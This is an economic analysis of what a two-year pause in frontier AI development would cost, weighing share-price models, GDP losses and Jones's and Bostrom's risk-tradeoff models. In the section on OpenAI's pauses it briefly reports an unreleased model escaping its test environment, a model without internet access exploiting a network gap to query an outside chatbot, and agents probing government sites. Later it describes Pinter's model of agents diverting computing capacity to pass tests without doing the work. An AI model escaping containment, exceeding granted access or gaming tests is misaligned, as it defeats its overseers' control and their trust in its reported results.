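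Cheaper borrowing would also help. Goldman's Jan Hatzius expects higher long-term interest rates to subtract a total of 0.6 percent from GDP if they last, and attributes them partly to AI-linked borrowing. If a pause reversed a quarter of that loss, it would add back 0.15 percent of GDP, half of what Shearing expects a pullback to subtract.

The estimate also depends on how investment would have changed without a pause, and forecasters disagree about that. Goldman expects global AI investment to rise from $1.1 trillion in 2026 to $1.8 trillion in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Goldman Projects Global AI Investment Will Reach $1.8 Trillion in 2027* (2026). Capital Economics expects growth to slow in 2027 and investment to fall in 2028. If Capital Economics is right, a pause that began in 2028 would coincide with a fall that would have happened anyway, and many people would blame the pause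 for all of it.

### How markets reacted to the calls for a slowdown

Investors' reaction to Amodei's September essay could show what they thought a slowdown would do. He published it on a Saturday, Altman and Musk agreed over the weekend, and American markets opened on Monday, 14 September.

*AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (Choe, 2026) reports that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell only 0.5 percent, and that more of its shares rose than fell. Chipmakers fell much more. *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향* (정, 2026) reports that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI models, lost 3.4 percent and an index of semiconductor companies lost 5.86 percent. The main Korean index dropped 3.3 percent, mostly because of two chipmakers, which fits Shearing's view of who would suffer.

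Shares in Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, some of the biggest spenders on AI, were up 1.4 to 2 percent on Monday morning, according to *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026). Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that if progress slows, these companies can stop adding data centres and collect the returns on those they already have. A company that earns $100 billion a year from its data centres and spends $80 billion on new ones has $20 billion left over. If it stops building, it has $100 billion, at least until its equipment wears out. Shares in the software companies Intuit, Adobe and Autodesk, which investors had earlier sold for fear of AI-powered competitors, rose 5 to 8 percent.

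That Monday's price moves partly transferred wealth from some shareholders to others. 第一财经's *AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026) put Nvidia's loss at $177 billion, but an estimate that counted only that loss would leave out the gains elsewhere.

It's also unclear how much of the fall Amodei caused. Oil prices were rising because of the war with Iran, and the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds reached 5 percent for the first time in nearly three years. Traders put the chance of an interest-rate rise that Wednesday at 88 percent, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell 10.7 percent in Tokyo, but Altman had just said that OpenAI would probably not go public before 2027, which would delay SoftBank's chance to sell its stake.

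Nvidia's shares had also begun to fall before the essay. 第一财经 reported that they lost 8.32 percent over the five trading days after 4 September. Those five days include the 14th, so the shares had already lost about 5.1 percent when Amodei published. Some of that earlier fall may reflect other warnings about safety, such as the resignation of the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon, but nobody can tell from the share price alone.

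Whatever the cause, the damage to the wider market didn't last. On 22 September the S&P 500 was 0.4 percent below its record, and the Nasdaq, which contains more technology companies, set a new one (Choe, *Wall Street holds near its record after Brent oil falls below $100*, 2026). AI shares have since had larger one-day falls for ordinary commercial reasons. On 4 December, Nvidia fell nearly 8 percent and the Nasdaq was down 2.4 percent in the afternoon, after reports that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets and that Nvidia might delay a regulatory filing (Inquisitr, *Nvidia drops nearly 8% as Nasdaq falls 2.4% in AI-led stock slide*, 2026).

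None of this shows that a pause would be cheap for shareholders. Investors react to a change in how likely a pause is, so roughly

change in price = change in the probability of a pause × change in price if it happens

If a pause would lower the market by 25 percent and the calls raised its probability by two percentage points, the market should fall by only half a percent. Investors had plenty of reason to think a pause unlikely. That same Monday, Trump dismissed the need for controls, and Luria pointed out that the laboratories had not announced a halt to training. In Reuters' *Analysis-Investors nervous about AI spending slowdown after industry warnings* (2026), Chuck Carlson, who runs the investment firm Horizon, said that cancelled orders and construction deals would be a problem, but that so far there was "just talk".

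### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused some training twice in 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. OpenAI paused training again in September, when a model that should have had no internet access found a gap in the network settings and got answers from an outside chatbot. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that this was the company's second pause in three months.

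On 28 September, the first trading day after OpenAI disclosed the second pause, the S&P 500 fell 0.77 percent and the Nasdaq 0.92 percent, slightly more than on the Monday after Amodei's essay. However, APA's *US-Börsen mit klaren Verlusten zum Wochenstart* (2026) gives several other causes. Hopes of a deal with Iran had faded, which pushed up oil prices and bond yields. Meta lost nearly 5 percent after a defeat in court, and Boeing lost almost 7 percent after it found a software fault in the 737 Max. Several chipmakers fell, one of them by 8.7 percent, but Nvidia rose 1.7 percent on a report that China might let its companies buy Nvidia's newest chips. The effect of OpenAI's pause cannot be separated from the effects of this other news.

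No one could have expected the pause to show up in GDP either. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) dates it from 20 September to 1 October. The company's existing models stayed on sale throughout, its rivals could go on training, and investors learned of the pause only when it was more than half over. An eleven-day halt by one company helps show whether a laboratory can stop, but it provides almost no evidence of what a two-year halt by everyone would cost.

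### McCluskey's model of a two-year pause

The only detailed estimate of how a long pause would affect share prices comes from a May 2026 post by the investor Peter McCluskey on the blog Bayesian Investor. McCluskey wanted to protect personal investments and predict how strongly people would oppose a pause, and the model is better suited to those purposes than to estimating what the economy would lose.

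In McCluskey's scenario, markets and voters are surprised in 2027 by how powerful AI has become. Late that year, governments decide to treat it as slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons. From the start of 2028, an international agency restricts all data centres above a threshold that roughly matches the best AI released in 2026. Development resumes in 2030 under moderate regulation. McCluskey then assumes the following:

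- The pause makes AI capabilities improve at a fifth of their unrestricted speed.
- Spending on training falls by 90 percent at first. Computing becomes cheaper as a result, so people run existing models more.
- Other high-performance computing slows by 15 percent, while robotics has about the same economic effect as it would have had anyway.
- After the pause, AI progresses at half its unrestricted rate.
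- Without a pause, GDP growth would rise gradually to 30 percent a year by 2040. McCluskey presents this mainly as what markets would expect in 2028.
- Interest rates in 2029 are about 7 percent with the pause and 11 percent without it.
- Share prices before the pause are not a bubble. Investors are mostly rational, but they briefly overreact when the pause begins.

These are the results for the middle set of assumptions:

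| Part of the market | Value before the pause | Immediate change | Change after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratories | $3 trillion | −68.9% | −63.9% |
| Semiconductors | $8 trillion | −56.2% | −49.5% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | −43.6% | −34.1% |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | −34.1% | −23.8% |
| Everything else | $35 trillion | −12.0% | −0.6% |
| All of these | $72 trillion | −27.8% | −17.6% |

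"Hyperscalers" are the companies with the largest data centres: Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. The total fall is $20 trillion at first and $12.7 trillion after a year. More than a third of the initial loss therefore comes from panic or forced selling that McCluskey expects to pass, so that part can't represent lost output.

Lower interest rates explain much of the recovery outside AI. A profit of $100 due in ten years is worth $35 today at an interest rate of 11 percent, but $51 at 7 percent. A pause that keeps rates lower therefore makes the future profits of a supermarket or a railway worth more today, even if those profits are somewhat smaller.

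### What the result depends on

McCluskey varied the main assumptions one at a time. The table gives the immediate fall in American shares:

| Assumption | Mild case | Middle case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| How central AI is to economic growth (0.4, 0.7, 0.95) | 22.5% | 27.8% | 31.8% |
| Share of AI's near-term value that needs new training runs (0.25, 0.5, 0.8) | 22.2% | 27.8% | 31.2% |
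| Growth in available computing power (40%, 63% slowing to 40%, 80%) | 24.1% | 27.8% | 30.8% |
| Progress after the pause, compared with no regulation (75%, 50%, 30%) | 24.5% | 27.8% | 30.3% |
| Length of the pause (one, two, four years) | 27.5% | 27.8% | 29.6% |
| Easy uses of AI still to come (few, moderate, many) | 27.1% | 27.8% | 28.4% |

The difference between "no AI" and "no better AI" depends on the share of value that needs new training runs. McCluskey's range of 0.25 to 0.8 for this share looks reasonable. With capabilities frozen in mid-2026, the task formula gave a loss of about 30 percent of AI's total productivity gain by 2030 in Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario and 84 percent in their extreme one.

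Those scenarios also suggest that McCluskey's two most influential assumptions are linked. If AI becomes central to growth, more of its value will probably come from models that don't exist yet. It therefore makes sense to vary the two assumptions together, which McCluskey also did. American shares then fall by 18.9 percent if both are low and 35.9 percent if both are high, a wider range than varying either one alone produces.

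The length of the pause hardly matters in the model, which is odd for a model of a pause. Making it four times as long, from one year to four, adds only 2.1 percentage points to the fall in shares. McCluskey's forecast of AI revenue suggests why:

| Year | AI revenue without a pause | With the pause | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $0.93 trillion | $0.93 trillion | – |
| 2028 | $1.52 trillion | $0.91 trillion | $0.60 trillion |
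| 2029 | $2.43 trillion | $1.22 trillion | $1.22 trillion |
| 2030 | $3.84 trillion | $1.67 trillion | $2.17 trillion |
| 2035 | $32.4 trillion | $7.4 trillion | $25.0 trillion |
| 2040 | $200.6 trillion | $26.0 trillion | $174.6 trillion |

Revenue falls by 2 percent in the first year of the pause but grows by 33 percent in the second. In 2030, after the pause, it grows by 38 percent. If revenue can grow nearly as fast in a year of pause as in a year of regulated progress, extending the pause can't do much further harm.

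After the pause, from 2030 onwards, revenue grows at about 65 percent of its unrestricted rate every year and never catches up. If development had resumed at full speed after the two-year delay, revenue in 2040 would be $100.9 trillion, the level the unrestricted path reaches in 2038. The delay therefore explains about $100 trillion of the $175 trillion gap, and slower growth afterwards explains the other $75 trillion. By 2040, AI revenue is about five and a half years behind the unrestricted path. McCluskey estimated the effect of a pause followed by a partial cap, so anyone who quotes the figures for a pause alone will overstate its cost.

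### Why $112 trillion is not the cost of a pause

McCluskey puts the present value of the forgone revenue at $111.9 trillion, nearly four times American GDP. The revenue forgone each year adds up to $543 trillion before discounting, so this figure implies a discount rate of roughly 16 to 18 percent a year. At 7 percent, the interest rate McCluskey expects under a pause, the present value would be about $260 trillion.

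At the implied discount rate, about three-quarters of the $112 trillion comes from 2036 to 2040, and less than 2 percent comes from the two years of the pause. The estimate therefore depends mostly on a forecast for the years after 2035, in which AI revenue on the unrestricted path exceeds current world output by 2039. A simple two-year delay, with full-speed growth afterwards, would cost about $74 trillion.

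AI revenue could reach $200 trillion in 2040 only with the explosive growth that McCluskey assumes. World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. If growth rose steadily from 3 percent in 2027 to 30 percent in 2040, the world economy would become about eight times as large, and AI revenue would be about a fifth of it. If growth stayed at 3 percent, $200 trillion would exceed world output. Most economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expect growth far closer to 3 percent than to 30, even if AI progresses rapidly.

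Even if the revenue forecast is right, adding up companies' revenues can count the same spending more than once, which GDP does not. Suppose a family pays an AI laboratory $100, the laboratory pays a cloud company $60 of that for computing, and the cloud company pays a power company $20 for electricity. The three companies' revenues add up to $180, but GDP rises by only $100. If the family didn't buy the AI, it would probably spend the $100 on something else, and the engineers and electricity would be used elsewhere. However, revenue also leaves out the family's consumer surplus, which is the value it gets from the AI beyond the $100 it pays.

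McCluskey's output includes an "implied AI sector market cap loss" of $839.5 trillion, which can't be right because the AI sectors in the model are worth only $37 trillion before the pause. The figure is 7.5 times the present value of the forgone revenue. The multiplier looks like a ratio of share price to one year's sales, applied by mistake to a sum that already covers thirteen years.

The falls in share prices don't seem to depend on this mistake. The AI sectors lose $15.8 trillion in market value when the pause begins. If companies kept a fifth of their revenue as profit, $112 trillion of lost revenue would mean $22 trillion of lost profit, which is of the same order of magnitude.

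The market reaction in September is another rough check on McCluskey's model. If a pause would lower the S&P 500 by 27.8 percent, the index's 0.48 percent fall on 14 September implies that the chance of a pause rose by 1.7 percentage points. But chipmakers fell 5.86 percent, and if a pause would lower their shares by McCluskey's 56 percent, that implies a rise of 10 points. The hyperscalers should then have lost about 3.5 percent, but three of them rose. One noisy day can't refute the model, and the calls were for something milder than McCluskey's pause. Still, investors seem to have thought the hyperscalers would benefit from building less. If Luria is right about that, the model's 34 percent fall for the hyperscalers is too pessimistic.

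### Objections from readers

Readers who commented on the model raised some of the same problems. One thought that it treated the market as if it were the economy. The reader also pointed out that investors who leave AI shares put their money into the next most promising companies, and that the wider economy adjusts in a similar way but more slowly, as firms build other things and workers retrain. On this view, the long-term cost of a pause comes mostly through productivity. McCluskey's own figures are partly consistent with this, since shares outside AI have almost recovered after a year, but those shares never gain, whereas the software companies' shares did in September.

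Other readers asked how likely the scenario was, and how they could bet against a pause in 2027. The model estimates how far shares would fall if a pause happened, so an investor also needs the probability of a pause. If that probability were 10 percent, the expected immediate loss on American shares would be 2.8 percent. McCluskey thinks a pause is more likely than most people do, and was selling 1 to 2 percent of AI shares a week. McCluskey also expected to support a pause by the time it became politically feasible, and had given money to groups preparing for one. About a third of McCluskey's wealth was in the chipmaker Micron, so McCluskey stood to lose a good deal from a pause.

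Another reader, who favours a pause, questioned the unrestricted path. This reader argued that only the mass replacement of human workers could justify investors' valuations of the frontier laboratories, and that AI is already deeply unpopular before most of the job losses have begun. If voters would not tolerate mass replacement, governments might tax or restrict AI heavily even without a pause. Some of the $200 trillion a year would then not be produced in either case, and would not count as a loss caused by a pause.

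## Setting the loss against the harm avoided

To get from a gross loss to a net loss, an estimator has to put a value on the harm that the restriction prevents. If that harm is a catastrophe that could kill everyone, a restriction pays for itself when

fall in the probability of catastrophe × value of avoiding it > gross loss

Economists estimate the value of avoiding a death from how people trade money against small risks of death. American agencies use about $10 million per "statistical life". At that rate, a person would pay $10,000 to remove a one-in-a-thousand risk of dying.

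Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applies this figure to AI. At that rate, avoiding one percentage point of mortality risk is worth $100,000 a person, more than annual US GDP per person. Jones wrote the paper as a Stanford economist and has been on leave as a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026, according to a note on Jones's later essay about AI and growth.

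### The smallest risk reduction that would justify a delay

The table applies the rule to a two-year pause, with GDP per person at $90,000 and a discount rate of 5 percent. The pause lowers growth from 3 to 2 percent in the first three rows and from 10 to 2 percent in the last.

| Two-year pause | Loss per person | Fall in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch-up within two more years | $3,300 | 0.03 points |
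| No catch-up, first twenty years | $28,000 | 0.28 points |
| No catch-up, endless horizon | $89,000 | 0.89 points |
| Very fast growth interrupted, no catch-up, first twenty years | $420,000 | 4.2 points |

By the same rule, Sytsma's estimate for forgoing AI agents until 2045 requires a fall of 1.1 to 2.5 points.

The smaller the initial risk, the larger the share of it a pause would have to remove to reach these figures. To lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.89 percentage points, a pause would have to remove about an eleventh of the risk if the chance starts at 10 percent, and nearly all of it if the chance starts at 1 percent.

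The required fall in risk is larger if the catastrophe would come later. A 40-year-old with 40 years left will have 30 left in a decade, so Jones reduces the value of a life from $10 million to $7.5 million for a risk ten years away, then discounts it by 1 percent a year. Avoiding a percentage point of risk is then worth about $68,000, which raises the middle two figures in the table to 0.4 and 1.3 points. Discounting lives at 5 percent, the table's rate for output, would raise them to 0.6 and 1.9.

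The rule also works best for small changes in risk. At $100,000 per percentage point, removing a 50 percent risk would be worth $5 million per person, more than most people will ever earn.

### Spending money instead of time

A pause is only one way to reduce risk, so its cost has to compare well with the costs of the alternatives. If safety research could remove a percentage point of risk for $20,000 per person, giving up $89,000 of output per person to remove the same point would be wasteful.

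Jones models how much to spend over ten years on research to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. In the main case, the risk is 1 percent, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best amount is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year. Across 10 million random combinations of assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1 percent, but in a third of them it is zero because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it.

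These results don't fit Jones's own valuation of risk. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 a person, but the resulting drop in risk from 1 to 0.67 percent is worth about $33,000 by that valuation. The equations in the March 2025 draft seem to include the benefits of ten years of spending but the cost of only one.

Counting all ten years' costs has the same effect in the main case as dividing the risk by ten. The best amount to spend is then 15.8 percent of GDP for a risk of 10 percent, 8.3 percent for a risk of 5 percent, and zero for a risk of 1 percent. Surveyed AI researchers typically put the risk at 5 to 10 percent, so very large spending could still be worthwhile, but the claim that even a 1 percent risk justifies it no longer holds.

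### Jones's AI dilemma

Estimates in dollars count an extra $1,000 as equally valuable to everyone, however rich they have become. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) drops that assumption. In its simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent chance of human extinction each year, and people choose how long to use it.

Write v for the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. For the average American, v is about 6, since a year of life is worth about $250,000 and Jones puts consumption at about $40,000. One more year of AI brings a gain of g and an expected loss of δ × v, so people should continue until

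v = g / δ

With these numbers, they should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which the model expresses with the parameter γ in

u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

Here u is the satisfaction a person gets from consuming c in a year, and ū is a constant that makes life better than death. If γ is 1, the last term becomes the logarithm of c, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and satisfaction can never exceed ū, however much the person consumes.

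With γ at 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk. If the annual risk is 2 percent instead of 1, g/δ is 5, which is already below 6, so they should never start.

In a richer version, people decide once whether to adopt AI, and the whole risk comes at the moment of adoption. AI may also halve the death rate from other causes, from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting:

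| | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth barely raises the acceptable risk, but longer lives raise it a great deal. Extra wealth adds little because a second car is worth less than the first, while a lower chance of dying from cancer directly offsets a higher chance of dying in an AI catastrophe. Arguments for faster AI development that use this model therefore depend mainly on medical progress rather than GDP growth.

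These limits apply to a choice between AI and no AI. Jones doesn't evaluate a delay, but the same equations apply to one. Suppose adoption carries a 3 percent risk, and the economy grows by 2 percent a year while people wait. A two-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by at least 1.4 percentage points when γ is 1, or at least 0.3 points when γ is 2. If AI would also lengthen lives, the required reduction when γ is 2 rises to 1.2 points.

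The dollar calculation produces a much higher figure, 4.2 points, largely because it gives full weight to dollars that would go to people already several times richer.

### Adding pauses to the model

Houlden (2024), in a post also called *The AI Dilemma*, extended the first version of the model to include pauses. In the extended model, AI brings 30 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk, while the economy grows by 2 percent a year when AI is off. A six-month pause lowers the annual risk to 0.95 or 0.9 percent.

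In most cases, the pause made people worse off, by up to roughly 0.4 percent of the value of the future. It helped only when extra consumption kept much of its value and either the discount rate was low or the pause achieved the larger cut in risk. The biggest gain was 3.27 percent. A pause helps most when people care more about getting richer because they would go on to use the AI for decades, and so would benefit from the lower annual risk for longer.

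Houlden then let people choose the length of the pause, with the risk falling by about 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. At the slower rate, a five-year pause cuts the annual risk from 1 to 0.6 percent, and a 13-year pause to 0.27 percent. In the original results, the best choice was not to pause unless risk fell quickly and either the discount rate was low or extra consumption kept its value.

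In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code for these results. The code had selected the best answer among nearby ones instead of searching them all. The corrected code finds worthwhile pauses that the original missed, which strengthens the case for pausing. The correction doesn't test the model's assumption that waiting makes AI safer.

### Lost investment, and slightly less AI

In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, Wolfers (2026) argues that Americans should get more comfortable with losing their bet on AI. The money invested so far amounts to a year or two of GDP growth, whereas the possible gains and harm might each be quadrillions of dollars or more.

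This is a good reason not to let past investment decide the matter, but it doesn't make a slowdown cheap, because a slowdown would also postpone the gains from AI. Wolfers and Vanek Smith (2026) calculate in *One Quadrillion Dollars* that if AI permanently raised American productivity by 50 percent, the extra $15 trillion a year would be worth about $300 trillion today at a 5 percent interest rate.

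Delaying that whole stream of gains by two years would cost about $28 trillion, or $82,000 per American, and would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.8 percentage points. The cost is less than a tenth of the $300 trillion because the gains would still arrive, two years later. Wolfers's conclusion still holds, provided that slowing down does lower the risk by about one percentage point.

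A restriction might raise welfare even if it doesn't prevent an extinction. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms that give computing capacity to AI agents. The agents use some of it for unauthorised purposes, such as passing a test without doing the work. As the total capacity they divert grows, so does the chance of an event that destroys part of everyone's output. Because one firm's capacity hardly affects this risk, each investor treats it as fixed, and together they build too much capacity.

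In the one-sector version, a small coordinated cut in capacity makes people better off under certain conditions. The last unit of capacity earns its owner barely more than it costs, so society loses almost nothing by giving it up, while everyone gains from the lower risk. This reasoning applies to small cuts but not to a two-year halt, which would also remove capacity worth far more than it costs.

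The result can also reverse, as in a two-sector example where more AI in device factories raises the price of software. Software agents then do more useful work, total diversion falls, and people gain from having more AI. Pinter also finds that moving some spending from capacity to checking the agents' work can raise welfare, which suggests a cheaper remedy than a pause. When Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible values for the economic model's inputs, their central answers implied little diversion for now.

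### When AI is most of growth

Matthew Barnett, a cofounder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, thinks the cost of stopping AI will keep rising. He argues that if AI can replace human labour, growth could become ten times as fast, and AI would drive nearly all of it. Stopping AI would then stop most progress, much as pausing electricity in 1880 would have held back most later inventions. This is his reply to supporters of a pause, who often say that they favour technology and growth and make one exception for AI.

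The last row of the break-even table comes close to this situation, and the required fall in risk there is 15 times as large as in the ordinary case. The argument is therefore serious if growth has reached 10 percent, but much weaker while AI adds only a fraction of a percentage point to annual growth. It also suggests that, for a given reduction in risk, a pause costs less early than late.

Barnett's comparison also treats a halt in AI development as a halt in its use. One commenter answered that economic growth would still rise above 5 percent a year if AI's general intelligence stopped improving in 2027, because people would keep adapting it to robots, which would replace at least a tenth of manual labour by 2030. Barnett was confident that robots would not replace that much labour by then, with or without a pause, and added that a limit on chips would slow their training too. If Barnett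 is right about robots, existing AI would do less to sustain growth during a pause, but unrestricted AI would also take longer to produce the explosive growth that makes a pause so expensive.

### Deaths and poverty during a delay

About 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. Bostrom (2026) uses the daily figure in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to argue that waiting is dangerous too. No restriction could be responsible for all of these deaths, since even excellent AI would not prevent every death at once.

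If better models would have prevented a tenth of these deaths, a two-year delay would lead to about 12 million more deaths, or 0.15 percent of the world's population. If every life counts equally, the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by a further 0.15 percentage points to offset these deaths. That is more than half of the 0.28 points needed to offset the lost output over twenty years, so an estimate that covers only GDP can miss a large part of the loss.

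This assumes that the treatments would have arrived on time. Bostrom doubts that AI just short of human level would reduce death rates quickly, because new medicines need long clinical trials and then years to reach most of the world. If hospitals' capacity to run trials already limits the supply of new drugs, a two-year delay in AI may delay treatments by only a few months.

The effect on poverty is harder to price, and a dollar total leaves most of it out. A 1 percent loss takes only $10 from someone living on $1,000 a year and $900 from an American with an income of $90,000, though the poorer person probably suffers more. In Jones's model, richer and poorer people can also have very different interests in using AI. With γ at 2 and an annual extinction risk of 2 percent, the average American should refuse to use AI at all, while someone who consumes half as much should want to keep using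 it until their consumption has risen by 71 percent.

Poor countries would suffer these losses only if the gains from better AI would have reached them quickly. If new models mainly raise incomes in rich countries for the first decade, a two-year pause does little to prolong poverty elsewhere.

### Bostrom's patient

Bostrom, a philosopher, compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to risky surgery for a fatal condition. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With it, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, building it at once raises life expectancy when

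(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97 percent. If the treatments added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

Comparing only launching now with never launching makes the limit on acceptable risk look more permissive than it is, because people can also wait. Bostrom therefore adds safety research that lowers the risk over time to the model. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent of its current level each year. On Bostrom's assumptions, and without discounting, the best time to launch is after about nine years, when the risk is 19 percent. If research instead halves the risk every year, the best wait is just under four years, and the risk at launch is about 3 percent. If the risk starts at 10 percent and falls at the slower rate, the best choice is to launch immediately.

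The model's estimate of the loss from a short delay is too high because it spreads deaths evenly over time, so that 2.5 percent of people die each year. At 170,000 deaths a day, the actual rate is less than 0.8 percent, because most people are not yet old. If the risk starts at 10 percent, a two-year delay has to lower it by about 4.5 percentage points to be worthwhile at the model's death rate, but by only about 1.2 points at the actual rate.

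Bostrom argues that in many cases the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully, because researchers could learn fastest once they had the finished system to study. A pause in training that began today would come before they had it. If Bostrom is right about when safety research is most productive, an early pause would improve safety less than a late one of the same length.

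### Whose lives count

All these calculations count only people alive today. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* notes that Bostrom set aside the interests of future generations, and that they would matter to an overall judgement. Jones shows that adding one future generation as large as the present one, whose members each have twice as much life ahead of them, triples the value of avoiding extinction and so cuts the required fall in risk by two-thirds.

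Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports governments spending much more on preventing catastrophe, without any appeal to the far future. They object to arguments from the far future because these would also justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now.

Barnett would instead lower the value placed on preventing human extinction. On Barnett's view, AIs will be part of the world that matters, so a future without humans need not be empty. Someone who agrees will need a larger fall in risk to justify the same delay.

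### Smaller costs and benefits

Estimates usually leave out cyberattacks, job losses and the benefits that users don't pay for. The only large figure for cyber harm comes from Amodei, who warned that a swarm of agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Preventing $500 billion of damage would be worth about $1,500 per American, or about 5 percent of the $28,000 in the break-even table. A pause might not prevent the damage, since attackers would keep their existing models and defenders would have to wait for better ones.

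Job losses are easy to count twice. When AI replaces a bookkeeper who earned $50,000, much of that sum goes to customers as lower prices or to owners as profit, so it isn't a loss to the economy. The real costs are the hardship and the output lost while the bookkeeper looks for work. Only the hardship needs to be counted separately, because GDP already includes the lost output. If a pause spared two million people two years of hardship that each would pay $20,000 a year to avoid, the benefit would be $80 billion, or about $240 per American.

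It is unclear how many jobs a pause would protect. In August 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported no widespread displacement, but found that an employment gap linked to AI had widened to 19 percent among young workers. Whatever part of that gap is due to AI was caused by existing models, which would stay in use during a pause.

On the other side, a pause would withhold benefits that users don't pay for. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the annual value that American users place on their chatbots rose by $37 billion, not counting growth in the number of users. If a two-year pause prevented another rise of that size in each year, users would lose a total of $111 billion by the end of it, or about $330 per American. These items largely cancel out, and none is large enough to determine whether a pause is worthwhile.

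### Whether a pause lowers the risk

The reduction in risk matters far more, but a pause might not achieve it. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. Development could move to secret programmes, to the military or to less careful countries, or it could speed up dangerously once the pause ends. A pause that came too early could seem pointless and make people unwilling to accept a later one. A temporary pause could also become permanent, and the loss would then be that of a cap.

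An estimator can average over these possibilities. Suppose a pause has a 60 percent chance of lowering the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points and a 40 percent chance of raising it by 1 point. The expected fall is 0.8 points. The value of the harm avoided then exceeds the loss from a two-year pause without catch-up if the estimator counts twenty years of losses, but not if the losses continue forever. In Gan's model, the effect ranged from a fall of about 20 points to a rise of about 20, depending on the design of the restriction and the productivity of safety research. The difference between a gross loss of $28,000 and one of $89,000 is minor compared with that range.

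Decision-makers may also have a different break-even point from the public. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* finds that a risk of a few percent can be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish decision-makers should accept even more. A laboratory's willingness to proceed is therefore weak evidence that proceeding is worthwhile for the public.

A pause could still have some value if it only postponed a catastrophe. If a year of life is worth $250,000, delaying a 10 percent chance of extinction by two years is worth $50,000 a person, which exceeds the twenty-year loss of $28,000. But the same calculation would justify another pause two years later, and another after that. Anyone who relies on it is in effect arguing for a permanent cap, and should weigh the benefit against the cost of a permanent cap.
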